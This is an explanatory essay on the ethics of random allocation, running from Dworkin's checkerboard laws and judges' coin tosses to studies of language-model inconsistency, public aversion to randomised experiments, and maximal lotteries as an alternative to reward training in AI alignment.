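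Westmoreland (1991), in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*, disputes an earlier step in the argument, Dworkin's claim that justice permits the checkerboard. Dworkin reached that claim only by counting injustices and trying to minimise them. The same method would let a state convict an innocent person whenever this prevented two other injustices. If justice instead protects each individual from being used in this way, it already forbids the checkerboard. And if a state did adopt the principle of minimising injustices, the checkerboard would follow from that single principle and so would not violate integrity.

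This last point matters for any system that mixes behaviours. Suppose a hospital's triage system gives the last bed to the sicker patient on heads and to the patient more likely to survive on tails. The hospital could describe the system as switching between two rival principles, or as following the single principle that the two patients' claims are equal and each should have an even chance. Coherence alone doesn't determine which description is right, so we also have to decide whether the claims really are equal.

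The hospital's coin flip between protocols A and B is easier to defend, even on Dworkin's view. Peters notes that Dworkin required consistency only in matters of principle, not policy. If A and B differ only in their medical effects and the doctors accept both, the hospital doesn't have to deny one patient a right that it grants the next.

### Choosing a rule before you know your side

Dworkin asked whether people would have a reason to reject checkerboard laws before they knew which disputes would arise or which side they would take. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, an imaginary position in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society.

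Peters works through an example in which opinion is split 60 to 40 and nobody behind the veil knows whether the majority is right. He scores a law on a scale from 0 (it never does justice) to 100 (it always does).

| | If the majority is right | If the majority is wrong | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's law for everyone | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Checkerboard in proportion to opinion | 60 | 40 | 50 |

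The two methods tie on average, but the checkerboard has a better worst case, so anyone even slightly averse to risk would choose it. Peters considers such caution irrational, though theories of risk such as Buchak's allow it.

A better argument for him is that public debate may help people find the right answer. If the majority is right 60% of the time, its law scores 60 on average, while the checkerboard scores 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52. This gives people who trust debate that much a reason to let the majority decide, but those who trust it less, or who fear the worst case, may still find the checkerboard fair behind the veil, even if they would be very reluctant to explain it to a woman born in an even year.

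Peters also doubts that we can learn much from this exercise. We dislike the abortion law because we have views about abortion, and it isn't clear that we would have any reaction to checkerboards in general if we set all such views aside.

### Compromise is normal

Marmor thinks legislatures shouldn't aim for integrity at all, because reasonable people hold conflicting moral views, and the more coherent the law becomes, the closer it comes to imposing one side's morality on everybody. Legislators bargain, agencies with different purposes write different rules, and a new government leaves most of its predecessor's laws in place. He regards the resulting incoherence as a sign that power is divided and that losing parties still have influence, since he thinks a party that never has to compromise has too much power.

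This is a good case against requiring a whole legal system to follow one moral theory. It gives less support to the checkerboard, which Marmor doesn't try to defend. A law that permits abortion only in the early months of pregnancy may also be a compromise that few people would have chosen, but it applies to every woman, and many people on both sides consider the stage of pregnancy relevant. Each side gives up part of what it wants, whereas the checkerboard puts the whole burden on women born in even years.

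### How a birth year differs from a lottery

Birth dates can be part of a genuine lottery. In December 1969, American officials drew birth dates from a jar to decide the order in which they would call up young men for the Vietnam War. Each man's place depended on his birthday, but until the draw nobody knew which birthdays would come first.

The checkerboard law has no draw. Birth years are known in advance, so a woman born in an even year never has a chance, and legislators could pick whichever half of the years suited their own families. Tossing a coin to choose between odd and even years would take that choice away from legislators and give every woman the same chance beforehand. But a woman who lost that single toss would lose for every later pregnancy too. With a new draw for each pregnancy, she might win the next one, although she could no longer plan around the result.

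Peters imagines a real lottery that gives each woman who wants an abortion a 50% chance of getting one. He says that whether it treats women alike depends on whether we count the chance or the abortion itself as the treatment. Every woman has the same chance, but one may get an abortion while another doesn't.

Permission to have an abortion also differs from a kidney in that it isn't scarce. Bob has to go without because Ann has the only kidney, but one woman's abortion doesn't prevent another's. If women have a right to abortion, the lottery denies it to half of them when the state could have respected it for all. If abortion is wrong, the lottery permits half of the wrongs that the state could have forbidden. Scarcity may be part of why random hunting licences seem tolerable, since there may not be enough deer for everyone who wants to hunt.

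### What to tell the person who loses

Somebody must lose because of scarcity, but Bob can still ask why he was the one. After a fair coin toss, the doctors can tell him that his claim was as good as Ann's and that he could easily have won. In some lotteries with even odds, however, the loser could not easily have won.

Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, the doctors compare one stretch of Ann's and Bob's DNA and give the kidney to whoever has the longer sequence. Nobody knows the result in advance, and an outsider would give each of them a 50% chance. But if Bob loses, he couldn't easily have won. He would have needed different genes, and so a different egg or sperm, and the resulting child would probably have been someone else. If he had lost a coin toss, a slightly harder flick would have been enough for him to win.

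An old lottery can have a similar defect. Suppose two American men in their seventies need the same kidney, and the doctors give it to the one with the higher number from the 1969 draft lottery. The numbers were drawn at random, but they also shaped the men's lives. With a different number, the loser might have gone to war or stayed at home, married someone else and had another career. He can fairly say that if he had drawn the winning number, he would have become a very different man. A new coin toss would take little effort and let the doctors give him a better answer.

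Fleurbaey objects to Diamond that a spinning coin is much like a sealed device with the winner's name already inside. But even if the coin's starting conditions determine how it lands, a tiny change in them would have changed the winner, and we can't say that of a name someone put in the device on purpose.

This reason seems to have limited weight, since knowing that he nearly got a kidney won't keep Bob alive. It seems enough to favour the coin over the DNA test when both are available, but too little to show that the doctors had to hold a lottery at all. It is also the wrong reason to give Bob when the claims are unequal. If Ann was much sicker, the doctors should tell him that instead.

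### Judges who tossed coins

In 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed Judge James Michael Shull from office for misconduct that included tossing a coin to decide which parent would have a child for Christmas. New York's Commission on Judicial Conduct disciplined Judge Alan Friess, who in 1982 had used a coin toss to decide whether a defendant would spend 20 or 30 days in jail.

Both results of each toss may well have been acceptable. Either parent could reasonably have had the child, and a judge could probably have defended either sentence. But the people in court had a claim to have the judge consider and decide their case. Piller's lecturer, who marks essays by throwing dice, makes the same mistake.

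A judge might consider a case carefully and conclude that the two sides are exactly balanced. Tossing a coin would then carry out his judgement instead of replacing it. But unless he explains why the considerations balance, nobody else can distinguish him from a judge who never read the file. Courts also need to toss coins less often than hospitals do. If the evidence in a civil case is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses, and separated parents can usually take turns having their children at Christmas.

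Virginia does use chance when officials have no duty to make a judgement. In January 2018, election officials settled a tied race for the state's House of Delegates by drawing a name from a bowl. The voters had already made their judgement, and it wasn't the officials' job to decide which candidate deserved to win.

Language models sometimes recommend a lottery too. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models (seven of them both with and without extended reasoning) to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients were alike except that one had a history of smoking, heavy drinking or drug abuse. In an earlier study, 67.6% of human participants gave the kidney to the patient without that history. The models chose to decide randomly in 82.6% of trials.

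Hosseini and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning in cases where a model held the patient highly responsible and still chose the lottery. Most of these passages acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. If the passages are a fair guide to how the models chose, the lottery followed from a judgement that the two claims were equal, whereas the judges had avoided making a hard judgement. Many people would reject the models' judgement, but their objection would be that the claims were unequal, not that nobody had considered them.

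### The same question ten times

A model that always recommends a lottery is consistent. Whether models give the same answer to the same question is a separate matter. Hosseini and colleagues tested this by putting each scenario to each model in ten fresh sessions. They used a temperature of 1, where the model draws its words at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. They measured how often a model gave its most common answer on a rating scale. The median across models ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question.

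Hosseini and colleagues consider this quite uniform, since random answers would score about 20% on a five-point scale and 14% on a seven-point scale. It looks less uniform if we compare pairs of sessions. A model that gives its most common rating 84% of the time will give different ratings in at least 27% of pairs, and one that does so 63% of the time will differ in at least 47%. Still, many of these differences may be small, such as "agree" in one session and "somewhat agree" in another, and they don't determine who gets a kidney.

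### The same complaint in different words

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite real complaints about banks from a public American database in 36 styles. Each style was meant to suggest a writer of a certain age, education, social status and type of neighbourhood, and the models were told to keep every fact. Three systems then decided whether the bank should do nothing, take some corrective action or pay money. Two were older language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The third, Jev, gives a probability for each remedy, and Priest set its threshold so that it awarded money as often as the model it was being compared with.

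| | Versions awarded money | Two versions of a complaint get different decisions about money | Complaints with any such disagreement across the 36 styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4% | 2.6% to 3.3% | 10.0% to 12.6% |

The figures in the middle column look reassuring partly because most complaints get no money in any style. On average, GPT-4o-mini awards money in 86 of every 1,000 complaints. Rewriting all 1,000 in another style changes 38 decisions, and about half of those changes, 19, take money away. So someone who wins money would have had about a 22% chance of losing it with a different style. For GPT-5-mini, the same calculation gives 28%.

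Some rewrites altered facts. Two other language models compared a sample with the originals, and one flagged an important change in 3.3% of rewrites and the other in 11.7%. But these changes don't seem to explain much of the disagreement. Among rewrites that neither model flagged and whose dollar amounts matched, GPT-4o-mini still gave different decisions about money in 4.7% of pairs, compared with 5.0% among all rewrites of the same complaints.

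The systems did respond to the content of the complaints. Priest had 200 of them edited in two ways, once to add a documented bank error and once to make the problem the customer's own fault. The difference in how the systems treated the two versions was at least 49 times as large as any system's biggest average gap between social groups. Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but no two groups' rates of monetary awards differed by more than half a percentage point. An audit that compared only group averages would have missed most of the inconsistency, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

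### Sampling noise and sensitivity to wording

A model can treat like cases differently in two ways. It can give different answers to the same text because it samples them at random, which is sampling noise. It can also give different answers to two texts that mean the same thing because it calculates different probabilities for them, which is sensitivity to wording. The ten sessions in the kidney study measured sampling noise, while the bank study mostly measured sensitivity to wording. Priest separated the two for Jev by recording how much probability moved from one remedy to another after each kind of change.

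| Change | Probability that moved, on average |
|---|---|
| None, the same text again | 2.1% |
| Remedies listed in reverse order | 5.8% |
| New wording, same kind of writer | 9.1% |
| New wording, different kind of writer | 9.2% |

Rewording a complaint mattered about four times as much as running it again, while changing the kind of writer added almost nothing.

Developers can reduce sampling noise by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word. This does not remove sensitivity to wording, a point Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) stress in their review of earlier research in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*. GPT-4o-mini's 3.8% came from runs at temperature zero. Some noise also remains. When Priest later gave the model identical texts again at that setting, it chose the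 same remedy 97.2% of the time.

A deterministic setting can also increase the effect of wording. Suppose a model answers either "refund" or "no refund", and two versions of one complaint give "refund" the probabilities in the first column.

| Chance of a refund, by version | Answers differ if the model samples | Answers differ if it always picks the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 42% | 0% |
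| 70% and 60% | 46% | 0% |
| 60% and 40% | 52% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the deterministic setting removes all disagreement. In the last row, it turns a moderate difference in the chances of a refund into a refund for one customer and nothing for the other, however often they ask. The policy is still deterministic, but the model treats a customer's exact wording as part of her situation, when the bank should consider only the facts.

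Such a model resembles the checkerboard law, with phrasing in place of birth years. A customer who loses through sampling noise has at least had the same chance as anyone who sent the same text. One who loses because of her wording could easily have won with a different sentence, but she had no way of knowing which one would work. Neither point justifies the result, since refunds aren't scarce in the way kidneys are. Like the parents in Shull's court, the customer was owed a decision on the facts. If every bank buys the same system, she may also get the same bad answer from all of them.

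A fix for one kind of inconsistency doesn't necessarily help with another. Priest rewrote every complaint in a single plain style before GPT-4o-mini decided it. This cut the gaps linked to education and social status by about 90%, but had no clear effect on how often versions of the same complaint got different outcomes. Taking a majority vote over three standard styles reduced disagreement about money only from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could be chance. Prabhune and colleagues train a small model on groups of equivalent questions and reward it when its answers within a group are equally informative. They report less variation, but their test questions differed only in whether the user was male or female, so it is uncertain whether the method would help a customer who phrases her complaint unusually.

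## What people say about random assignment between two acceptable policies

A bank customer who misses a refund through sampling noise will probably never find out. When people do learn that they were assigned at random, they sometimes object, even if they would have accepted either option had everyone received it. In 2018 Pearson Education drew public criticism for randomly giving schools different versions of its teaching software. Two versions displayed encouraging messages and a third displayed none. No one seems to have complained about the old software, which had no messages, and few people would have complained if every student had received the messages.

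In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested whether people commonly object to random assignment between two acceptable policies. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine areas from hospital care to the design of self-driving cars. Participants usually rated random assignment worse than either policy on its own.

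### Badges and posters

In their first story, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections from catheters, the thin tubes that doctors insert into patients. The director thinks a checklist of standard safety precautions might help. Each participant read about one of these decisions:

- Badge: every doctor who performs the procedure will have the precautions on the back of their ID badge.
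- Poster: every room where doctors perform the procedure will have a poster of the precautions.
- Experiment: the director will randomly assign each patient to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster.

Some of those who read about the experiment also read that, after a year, all patients would get whichever method had the higher survival rate. Participants then rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The poster averaged 4.35, the badge 3.93 and the experiment 2.74. This information made almost no difference to ratings of the experiment, in this story or in others.

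The director asks nobody for consent in any version, and a patient assigned to a doctor with a badge in the experiment gets the same care as she would if all doctors had badges. Meyer and colleagues therefore found the experiment's low rating puzzling. They saw much the same pattern among staff at a large American health system. The effect was smaller in stories set outside hospitals, and there was no clear effect for one topic, basic income. In the story about self-driving cars, 11.5% of participants objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to an experiment comparing them.

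### Two desserts

Each participant rated only one decision, so a simpler explanation is possible. *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) illustrates it with two desserts, one containing dairy and the other peanuts. Suppose 30% of the guests at a dinner can't digest dairy and a different 30% are allergic to peanuts. If the host serves everyone the same dessert, 30% object, whichever dessert it is. If the host draws a dessert at random for each guest, 60% object, although none of them minds randomness.

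The table adds up what happens to 100 guests.

| | Guests who object beforehand | Guests who get a dessert they can't eat |
|---|---|---|
| Dairy for everyone | 30 | 30 |
| Peanuts for everyone | 30 | 30 |
| Random draw for each guest | 60 | 30 on average |
| Ask each guest first | 0 | 0 |

The random draw doubles the number of objections without increasing the expected number of guests who go without dessert. Before the draw, 60 guests can object because each has an even chance of getting a dessert they can't eat, but only about half of them still have a reason to object afterwards.

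A standard of the form "most people accept it" can approve two options but reject a random draw between them. Each dessert passes because 70% of the guests accept it, but the draw fails because only 40% accept it. No guest has unusual preferences, since everyone who accepts both desserts also accepts the draw. This result is possible because the standard counts people, and different people may reject each option.

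A stricter pass mark doesn't remove the problem unless it requires unanimous acceptance. If two options are each acceptable to a share q of people, the share who accept both could be as low as 2q − 1, so each option needs more than 75% support to guarantee that a majority accepts a random choice between them. With ten options, each needs more than 95%. If ten options each have 90% support and different people object to each, nobody accepts the mixture. To find out how many users would accept a system that draws among several behaviours, a developer has to ask the same users about all of them, rather than a separate group about each.

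Objections to the two policies could together explain the result about self-driving cars, since 11.5% and 19% add up to 30.5%, slightly more than the 28% who objected to the experiment. But some people may object to both policies, so 30.5% is an upper limit on the share who object to at least one. To estimate the overlap, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 99 new people to rate both policies in each of seven scenarios from the original research, and found a correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings. They then paired the original ratings to match this correlation, and treated the lower rating in each pair as one person's view of the worse policy. These lower ratings averaged 3.44, while ratings of the experiments averaged 3.48. Measured this way, the aversion to experiments disappeared in all seven scenarios. Meyer's team denied that their own analysis was faulty, and described this one as an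 additional exercise that combined new data with old.

Dietvorst and colleagues criticised the design of the story about badges and posters and of a similar one about blood pressure drugs, though they did not re-analyse either. A director who runs the experiment evidently knows about badges and posters, and could use both. By giving each patient only one, the director may be letting people die to save the cost of printing. Participants who read only about badges would not think of this. In the drug story, only the doctor who runs the experiment seems unsure how to treat his patients, and he may be breaking the law by running a trial without oversight.

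### Asking the same people about all three options

The direct way to rule out pooling is to have each person rate both policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) did this in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* with 1,955 people, each of whom read one of five stories. The table compares the experiment with the policy each person liked less.

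| | Average rating of the less-liked policy | Average rating of the experiment | Objected only to the experiment | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked it worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% | 37% | 46% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% | 34% | 49% |
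| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% | 42% | 31% |

Across the five stories, 37% of participants rated the experiment below both policies, and 24% called it inappropriate without calling either policy inappropriate. Pooling can't explain these figures, because they compare each person's rating of the experiment with the same person's ratings of the policies. If we treat the experiment as a mixture, the 37% have non-convex preferences. The 24% also show that one person's acceptable set can contain A and B but not a random choice between them.

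The story about self-driving cars was the exception. On average, people rated the experiment above the policy they liked less, so it passed the stricter test that Dietvorst and colleagues had proposed. But 16% objected only to the experiment, which the average doesn't show because many others thought one of the two policies was worse than it.

In the drug story, the result depends heavily on the measure. Most participants ranked the experiment first, most of the others ranked it last, and hardly anyone put it in the middle. The experiment would have won a vote, but its average rating was about half a point below that of either drug because many of those who ranked it last rated it very low. A developer would therefore randomise to follow the most popular choice, but choose a single drug for everyone to get the highest average approval.

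The criticisms of the two medical stories still apply when each person judges all three options, because the director could use both badges and posters but withholds one. But Heck and colleagues found the same aversion in the stories about genetic testing and retirement plans, which their critics had considered better tests.

### Does the aversion generalise?

*Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) also challenged the finding. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Mažar and two colleagues ran seven studies of medical scenarios. One copied an original study exactly and got the same result. The other six changed the wording, offered more ways to respond and recruited people from several Western countries, and found no general aversion.

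Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the six studies changed too many things at once. Participants judged several hospitals instead of one doctor, used six scales instead of one, and read about past actions instead of present ones. Some scales did show aversion, and participants may have stopped paying attention to such long descriptions. Bas and colleagues are right that nobody can tell which change mattered. But if changes like these can remove the aversion, its size in any one scenario is a poor guide to how people would react to a real system.

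Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2024), in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,909 members of the public and 2,149 clinicians during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the story, between 28% and 57% of people rated the experiment below both treatments, and between 6% and 35% rated it above both. The second group never outnumbered the first. Opinion was most favourable towards the experiment comparing two vaccines, and 65% of the public ranked that experiment as the best option. One explanation is that everyone knew that nobody yet knew which vaccine was better. Nobody yet knew which mask rules were better either, but both the public and clinicians were clearly averse to testing them. Vogt and colleagues suggest that people overestimated how much was known about masks.

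Voters seem much more favourable. In *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, Dur, Non and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 2,114 Dutch voters about six policies with uncertain effects. A majority approved of experimenting with five of them. For four, the experiment was more popular than either adopting the policy or doing nothing. Support was strongest among people who had no firm opinion of the policy itself. *The e-word* (Fischer, Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues, 2024) reports a German survey of more than 1,900 people, 75% of whom supported trying out policies on a small scale first.

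These surveys contradict the American ones less directly than they seem to. The Dutch voters were comparing a new policy with no policy, and they had just read that its effects were uncertain. Someone can want the government to test a training scheme before paying for it nationwide and still dislike a doctor drawing lots between two approved drugs.

### Judging an experiment and choosing one

People also respond differently when asked to choose a policy than when asked to judge it morally. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied a German programme that helps poor households replace inefficient refrigerators. The organisers could send every household a letter stressing what it would lose by not taking part, put a reminder inside every refrigerator, or run an experiment that assigned the two methods at random. When participants had to say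 which option was morally most appropriate, 39% picked the experiment. When others had to say which they would choose, 61% did.

Another 500 people made the choice for real, knowing that their answer might decide what happened to 200 households. This time 72% chose the experiment, although they could also have kept the existing letter. So did 67% of 75 officials and charity staff. Some participants could later earn money by predicting how the households would respond, which gave them a selfish reason to want good data. Raising the chance of getting this opportunity from 10% to 90% did not significantly change the share who chose the experiment.

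Chlond and colleagues conclude that people weigh their moral doubts against what an experiment would teach them. Each participant could name only one option as the most appropriate, so although 39% named the experiment, the other 61% did not necessarily think it was wrong. In their version of the self-driving car story, only 21% named the experiment, but the same share named one of the two policies.

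When an AI system flips a coin between two treatments and never compares the results, the coin flip has no benefit to weigh against such doubts. Support for experiments in these studies is therefore weak evidence that people would support randomising for its own sake.

### What people object to

Meyer and colleagues asked participants to explain their ratings and sorted the answers from four of their studies. Of those who read about an experiment, 24% complained about experimenting on people, often using phrases such as "guinea pigs", and 18% complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Of the 791 who read about a single policy, one person complained about experimentation and fewer than 1% complained about consent or notice, although those policies were just as untested. In each study, at most 6% of those who read about an experiment criticised randomisation.

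Written comments can miss a dislike that people feel but don't express, so a further study put chance into every version of the story. In the story, patients at a walk-in clinic see whichever doctor is free, and some doctors prescribe drug A while others prescribe drug B. Even if Dr Jones gives all his patients drug A, a patient who walks in gets A or B largely by luck. Participants still rated his policy above an experiment in which he assigned the drugs at random. The gap was about 30% smaller than in a story that did not mention this luck, so a dislike of chance may explain some, but not most, of the original gap. People seem to tolerate luck that nobody arranged. If so, they may mind less when a language model's advice varies by accident than when a designer has randomized it on purpose, even if patients face the same odds.

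The difference may arise because a coin flip suggests that the person in charge doesn't know which option is better. In the studies that Meyer and colleagues analysed, 9.5% of participants wrote that the doctor, or some other expert, already knew or should know the right treatment. A doctor can seem to know it if he prescribes drug A to everyone, but he admits that he doesn't when he runs an experiment. *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research* found that patients were less willing to join a trial if its description said that doctors didn't know which treatment was better, but that random allocation had no clear effect.

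Fischer and colleagues used the word "experiment" in only some versions of their question and found that it made no difference to support overall. Consent matters more than the word does. Vogt and colleagues report from separate research that objections became less common, but did not disappear, when the story said that patients had agreed to take part. Among the Dutch voters, about a third considered the lack of consent a concern, a third did not, and a third had no view either way. They split in the same way over the unfairness of treating people unequally during an experiment.

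### Coin tosses without an experiment

To see what people think of chance itself, we need stories in which nobody is trying to learn anything. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) describes a hospital with one free intensive care bed and two crash victims who will both die without it. One is a 69-year-old woman who had the right of way, and the other is a 32-year-old man who caused the crash but has more years ahead of him. One group of Dutch students judged whether the reasons favoured either patient, and another chose between saving the woman, saving the man and tossing a coin. Two further versions were about fairness and about a kidney.

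| | Judged the reasons equally strong | Would toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Crash victims, most appropriate choice | 59% | 17% |
| Crash victims, fairest choice | 76% | 36% |
| Two patients, one kidney | 53% | 26% |

If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people who found the reasons equal would still have picked a patient themselves. More people favoured the coin when the question was about fairness, but most still rejected it.

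Keren and Teigen suggest that people dislike giving up control, associate coins with gambling, and expect a decision-maker to have reasons and take responsibility. Consistent with this, people in their research objected more to a coin than to the general idea of a random procedure, and were more open to a random procedure when the person deciding might be biased. They also cite a Swiss survey in which only 26% of respondents accepted a lottery for choosing where to store nuclear waste.

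These participants also had to name a single best option, so those who preferred picking a patient didn't necessarily think that tossing a coin would be wrong. Someone who thinks both courses are permissible might pick the man just to avoid gambling when someone is dying.

### When an algorithm draws the lot

There is less research on randomised algorithms, and its results are mixed. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) asked people what a developer should do when several models are equally good. Participants were comfortable with switching to a more complex model, but strongly disliked choosing at random. The study suggests that randomising seems too crude to people because they expect machine learning to find the best answer.

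In the three studies in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, many of the 935 participants wanted a machine to choose at random between the outcomes of a moral dilemma. Earlier surveys about self-driving cars mostly made people choose whom the car should hit, and found that they would sacrifice a small group to save a larger one. Some of those respondents might have preferred a random choice if offered one.

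The two results are compatible if people's views depend on whether they think a better answer is available. A more complex model might show who will repay a loan, but it can't show which of two pedestrians deserves to live, and any rule that picks one must favour some kind of person. However, the two projects differed in many other ways, and nobody seems to have asked the same people both kinds of question.

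### From ratings to right and wrong

Ratings are good evidence of how people will react to randomisation. If patients stay away from a hospital because it randomises, the coin flip does harm that neither treatment would have done alone. Meyer and colleagues warn that officials who expect objections may adopt an untested policy for everyone, or run their experiments in secret. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies find it easier to launch a programme on a large scale, even when its effects are uncertain, than to introduce it gradually so that researchers can study it.

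Whether an objection is justified depends on the reason behind it. Someone who dislikes the drug experiment because she thinks the doctor knows which drug is better is mistaken about the facts, and should drop her objection if she learns the truth. Yet her rating counts as much in the average as one based on a sound complaint. Objections about consent are harder to dismiss. Meyer and colleagues call them inconsistent, because a policy applied to everyone also lacks consent. But the inconsistency doesn't show which judgement to give up, and perhaps the director should have consulted patients about the badges too.

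One possible reason to require consent only for the experiment is that it uses patients to produce knowledge for the benefit of others. This reason would not apply to a triage system that uses a coin flip and produces no knowledge. The best defence of the experiment, that future patients will get the better treatment, would not apply either.

Finally, most of these participants were rating what should happen to other people. Nobody asked the 200 German households whether they wanted to be in an experiment, and the 72% who chose it for them could not consent on their behalf. The dinner guests, by contrast, had a direct stake in the dessert. Their objections were sound even though they did not object to chance itself, and the host could have resolved them all by asking about allergies.

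## Lotteries over answers when users or moral theories disagree

Companies that train language models ask people what they want, usually by showing them two answers to a question and recording which one they prefer. When these preferences conflict, the company still has to train one model, and some researchers think the company should aim for a lottery over answers instead of a single best answer.

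### A majority that goes round in a circle

Suppose a question has three possible answers, X, Y and Z, and the users fall into three equal groups.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Group 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Group 3 | Z | X | Y |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, groups 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and groups 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Whichever answer the model gives, two thirds of users prefer a particular alternative. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. There is no Condorcet winner here, meaning an answer that beats every other by a majority.

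A maximal lottery, an idea from the 1960s, deals with such cycles by randomising. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, explain it as a game. Two players each name an answer, and a player's payoff is the majority margin, meaning the share of users who prefer her answer minus the share who prefer her opponent's. Naming X against Y earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and naming Y against X loses the same amount. If M(i, j) is the margin of answer i over answer j, a maximal lottery p has the best guaranteed payoff against any lottery q the opponent might use:

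max over p of min over q of Σ p(i) q(j) M(i, j).

Let a player choose X, Y and Z with probabilities x, y and z. Her average payoff is

- (z − y)/3 if the opponent names X,
- (x − z)/3 if the opponent names Y,
- (y − x)/3 if the opponent names Z.

These three numbers add to zero, so at least one is negative unless they are all zero. They are all zero only when x = y = z = 1/3, which is therefore the maximal lottery. No single answer or other lottery can beat it on average.

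### Two ways to train a model

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, aims at the same object. A preference model first learns to predict how likely a person is to prefer one answer to another. The language model then competes against versions of itself, and training pushes it towards a policy π with the best worst-case win rate:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

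where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. The majority margin is just twice this probability minus one, so the best strategy is the same in both games. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove this on the assumption that people who are indifferent pick either answer equally often. In practice developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, so a trained model only approximates the maximal lottery.

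Standard reward training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives each answer a single score r. It fits the scores to the comparisons with the formula

P(X ≻ Y) = exp(r(X)) / (exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y))),

and then trains the model to produce answers with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data these scores rank answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. This is the ranking that Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, would give. In the cycle, X beats Y two thirds of the time and Z one third of the time, for an average of one half, and so do the other two answers. Small accidents of training then break the tie. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that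 a single score can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no cycle.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 comparisons from an imaginary population with cyclic preferences. A copy trained with a Nash-family method named each colour about a third of the time. The reward-trained copy always named green, although green had no more support than red or blue.

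The methods can also give the most weight to different answers. If groups 1, 2 and 3 make up 40%, 35% and 25% of users, the margins are 0.3 for X over Y, 0.5 for Y over Z and 0.2 for Z over X. In a cycle of three, the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% |
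| Reward training, fully optimised | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Reward training picks Y, mainly because few people rank it last. The maximal lottery gives Y the lowest probability. The first row also describes a possible policy, random dictatorship. The model in effect picks a user at random and gives her favourite answer, so each answer's probability equals its share of first choices.

### What the lottery guarantees

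Voting theorists compare methods by their axioms, the general properties a method always has. The table combines results from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Khalaf and colleagues, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| | Reward training | Maximal lottery | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one | No | Yes | No |
| Adding an exact copy of one answer leaves the other answers' chances alone | No | Yes | Yes |
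| Moving an answer up someone's ranking never lowers its chance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every answer's chance reflects its share of first choices | No | No | Yes |

The second property matters for language models because they can phrase one answer in thousands of ways. Under reward training, the number of paraphrases in the data can affect which answer wins. Exact copies of an answer don't change the result of a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near copies can, however slightly they differ.

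Adding an unpopular option also shouldn't change the choice between the others. In one of the colour tests, two fifths of the imaginary people ranked red first, green second and blue third, and three fifths ranked blue first, red second and green third. The reward-trained model output red, but switched to blue when the researchers removed green. The Nash-style model output blue, the majority's favourite, both times.

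The failure in the third row occurs because, in a cycle of three, the margin between X and Y sets the probability of Z. If some people move X above Y and the other margins stay the same, that margin grows. Z then becomes more likely and X less likely, even though more people now prefer X to Y.

Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how strongly, so any method can miss the answer that would do the most good overall. Halpern and colleagues also report that when even small differences in value settle people's choices, Nash learning has the smallest possible worst-case loss of total benefit, and the worst case for reward training is at least about twice as bad.

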